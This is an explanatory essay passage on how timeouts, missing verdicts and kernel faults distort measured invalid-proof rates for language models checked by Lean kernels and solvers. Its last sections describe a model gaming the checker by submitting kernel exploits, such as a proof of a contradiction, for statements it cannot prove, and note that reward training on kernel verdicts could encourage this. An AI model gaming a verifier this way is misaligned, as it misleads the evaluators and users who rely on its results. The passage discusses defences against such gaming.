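Dropping the timeouts gives a single figure, 50 out of 900, or 5.6%. This assumes that the unresolved outputs are invalid as often as the others, which is unlikely because timeouts are more common on hard problems. With three slots, each added exam triples the work for a simple solver that tries every schedule. If it needs one minute for 20 exams, it needs three minutes for 21 and about four hours for 25. With a five-minute limit, it will time out on every problem that has 22 or more exams and requires a full search. Language models also tend to make more mistakes on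 larger problems. If 30% of the 100 unresolved outputs were invalid, the overall rate would be 8%.

Impossible problems are especially likely to time out, because the solver can't stop early at a valid schedule. A person can easily see that eleven exams that all clash with one another won't fit into ten slots. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the basic form of reasoning behind most SAT solvers needs a number of steps that grows exponentially as problems of this type get larger. Dropping the timeouts could therefore remove many of a model's false claims to have a schedule.

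Checking a finished proof involves no open-ended search, but it can still take too long. One checker in the Lean Kernel Arena, written in the typesetting language TeX, returned verdicts on only 180 of the 247 tests with known answers (73%). All of those verdicts were correct, and the arena leaves missing verdicts out of its correctness scores. Most of the missing verdicts were on demanding tests. The checker completed 28 of 40 tests in a group of mostly small proofs but only 5 of 46 in a group meant to compare speed, and it timed out on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

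Developers may also accept more missing verdicts to make a checker safer. Since August, Lean's official kernel has not run calculations with numbers that take up more than 128 MB unless the user raises the limit. The limit keeps the arithmetic within a well-tested range, but it also blocks valid proofs that need larger numbers.

Some software reports a missing verdict as a rejection. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's page on nanoda, the Arena's setup for that checker does not distinguish a rejected proof from other kinds of failure. If 1,000 proofs produced 50 real rejections and 100 failures without a verdict, the measured rejection rate would be 15%. The true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, but readers could not work out that range from the published figure.

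Missing verdicts can make it impossible to rank two models. Suppose a second model has 880 acceptances, 100 rejections and 20 timeouts. Its true rate is between 10% and 12%, which lies inside the first model's range of 5% to 15%, so the data don't show which model is better. Dropping the timeouts would make the first model look much better, at 5.6% against 10.2%.

The best remedy is to rerun the unresolved outputs with more time or a faster checker. If that settled 80 of the first model's 100 timeouts, with 60 acceptances and 20 rejections, its range would narrow to between 7% and 9%. Checkers can differ greatly in speed. In the arena, the official Lean kernel took about 34 minutes of processor time on Mathlib, and the fastest entry took 63 seconds.

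### Accidental errors and deliberate searches

Kernel faults hardly affect the measured rate unless a model produces proofs that exploit them. Lean's developers say that the three faults Selsam reported need deliberately constructed input, and the Collatz fault needed code that bypassed Lean's usual checks. If 50 of 1,000 proofs are invalid and the kernel accidentally accepts one invalid proof in a thousand, which is probably far too pessimistic, the measured rate would fall from 5% to 4.995%. An answer grader that rejects 10% of correct answers would raise a 5% rate to about 14.5%. Unfaithful formal statements and weak test suites are also much larger sources of error than kernel faults, so an evaluator with limited time should examine those first.

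The comparison changes if the model, or the person using it, searches for faults. A mistake in one formal statement affects one problem, but a proof of a contradiction can be used to prove any statement. Suppose a model fails to prove 40% of the statements in a benchmark and submits an exploit for each one. The faulty kernel would accept everything, so the measured invalid rate would be 0% and the true rate 40%. The false acceptance rate *a* would rise from almost nothing to 100% without any change to the kernel.

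Models can already do much of this when people ask them to. After Selsam reported one of the August faults, an OpenAI agent produced two different exploits for it. That doesn't show that a model would use an exploit unprompted while trying to prove a theorem. But training with the kernel's verdict as the reward would encourage this, and a model that found a working exploit could repeat it on every problem. Searching for exploits also helps the developers, who can repair a fault quickly once somebody reports it.

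Evaluators should therefore keep the proofs as well as the scores. When developers repair a kernel, evaluators can run every stored proof through the new version and correct the published rate. Checking the proofs with a second kernel that shares no code with the first also makes an exploit harder to construct, though the August fault shows that one is still possible.

A further test is to include statements known to be false, such as the negations of established theorems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, that points to a fault in the kernel, the compiler or the statement. If it accepts none out of 200, the 95% Wilson interval for how often this model gets a false statement accepted is zero to 1.9%. That figure applies only to the version of the model tested, because further training against the same kernel could teach it a new exploit.
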